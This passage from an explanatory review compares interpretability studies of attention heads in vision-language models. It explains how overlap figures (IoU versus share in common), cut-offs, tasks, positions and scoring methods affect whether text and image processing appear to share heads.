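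The difference arises partly because the possible improvement depends on the starting accuracy. On the VOC photographs, the model answers 91.7% of image questions correctly without intervention, so no head can add more than 8.3 points. A head that could reverse many answers when the question is about the caption might therefore have a strong trend and still rank low for improvement. The model, prompts and intervention are the same here, and only the way of summarising the results differs.

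### Why the overlap figures differ

Some of these studies report IoU and others the share of heads in common. For two sets of k heads with m in common, the share is m/k and the IoU is m/(2k − m). Eight in ten is therefore an IoU of 8/12, or 0.67. The table converts the figures where possible:

| Comparison | Items compared | Share in common | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ananiadou: colour from text or a photograph | Top 10 heads | 80% | 0.67 |
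| Tran and colleagues, Qwen3-VL: text or image evidence | Top 4 heads | 25% | 0.14 |
| The same, larger sets | Heads | 55% | 0.38 |
| Tran and colleagues, three other models | Top 50 heads | 76–84% | 0.61–0.72 |
| Li and colleagues: text or image evidence | Top 5% of heads | 51% | about 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues: text or a picture of text | Top 5% of heads | 79% | about 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues: spoken or displayed digits | Top 5% of heads | 69–83% | 0.53–0.71 |
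| Nikankin and colleagues: last position | Heads and neurons | – | 0.38, normalised |
| Nikankin and colleagues: question | Heads and neurons | – | 0.12, normalised |

#### The cut-off

The number of heads compared can change the result even when the rankings stay the same. Suppose that a model has these two rankings, with a letter for each head:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–16 | 17–20 |
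|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H to P | Q to T |
| Image | E | F | A | G | B | C | D | H to P | U to X |

The top four heads for text and the top four for images have only head A in common, so the IoU is 1/7, or 0.14. The top seven are the same in both rankings, so the IoU is 1. The top twenty share 16 heads, for an IoU of 16/24, or 0.67. One could use the top four to argue that the best heads are specific to a modality, or the top twenty to argue that text and images share eight heads in ten.

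If A to G have nearly equal scores, changing a few questions could reorder them. To show that the top four depend on modality, one would also need to know how many stay in the top four with a new set of text questions. Tran and colleagues used only 30 questions for each modality, plus 30 with evidence in both.

They also report rank correlations, calculated over all heads in either set. For the top four heads, the correlation was −0.107 with the replacement score and −0.657 with plain attention. Negative values arise easily because a head in only one of the sets must rank high in one modality and lower in the other. In the invented example, the correlation is −0.29 for the top four heads, although the top seven are the same in both modalities, and 0.91 for the top twenty. Tran and colleagues found only 0.04 for their top twenty, so their text and image rankings differ much more than those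 in the example.

#### Task, position and score

The colour questions made a high overlap between the text and image rankings more likely. Each prompt had only one source for the answer, so a head that copies any colour it finds could rank high in both. Hua and colleagues' prompts contained two sources with different answers, so a head that reads only from the picture could change the result.

Other tasks require different processing for text and images. To count trees in a picture, a model has to recognise and separate them, whereas in a list it only has to match words. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on heads' outputs to identify which of eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic, a question needed. Of the heads associated with at least one function in Qwen2.5-VL-7B,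 only 18% were associated with more than one. If each function's heads are the top 10%, as in the paper's ablation tests, choosing them at random would give about 33%. No question came in both text and image form, so the result concerns differences between functions, not between modalities.

Position also accounts for part of the gap. Yu and Ananiadou measured head outputs at the last position, where Nikankin and colleagues found the most overlap. The 18% average includes the data positions, where the circuits had almost nothing in common, and individual neurons, which Yu and Ananiadou left out when they ranked heads.

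Finally, log-probability increase selects heads that write the answer directly, and the answer words are the same for text and images. Attribution patching also finds heads that prepare information for later components, and the retrieval scores measure where heads attend. This earlier processing can differ more between a sentence and a photograph than writing the answer does.

Because the studies differ in all these ways, their figures don't show how much each difference contributes. One test would be to apply attribution patching to the colour questions in LLaVA, rank only the heads at the last position, and compare the top ten. If eight were still the same, the scoring method would not explain the gap. One could then keep attribution patching and change the task.
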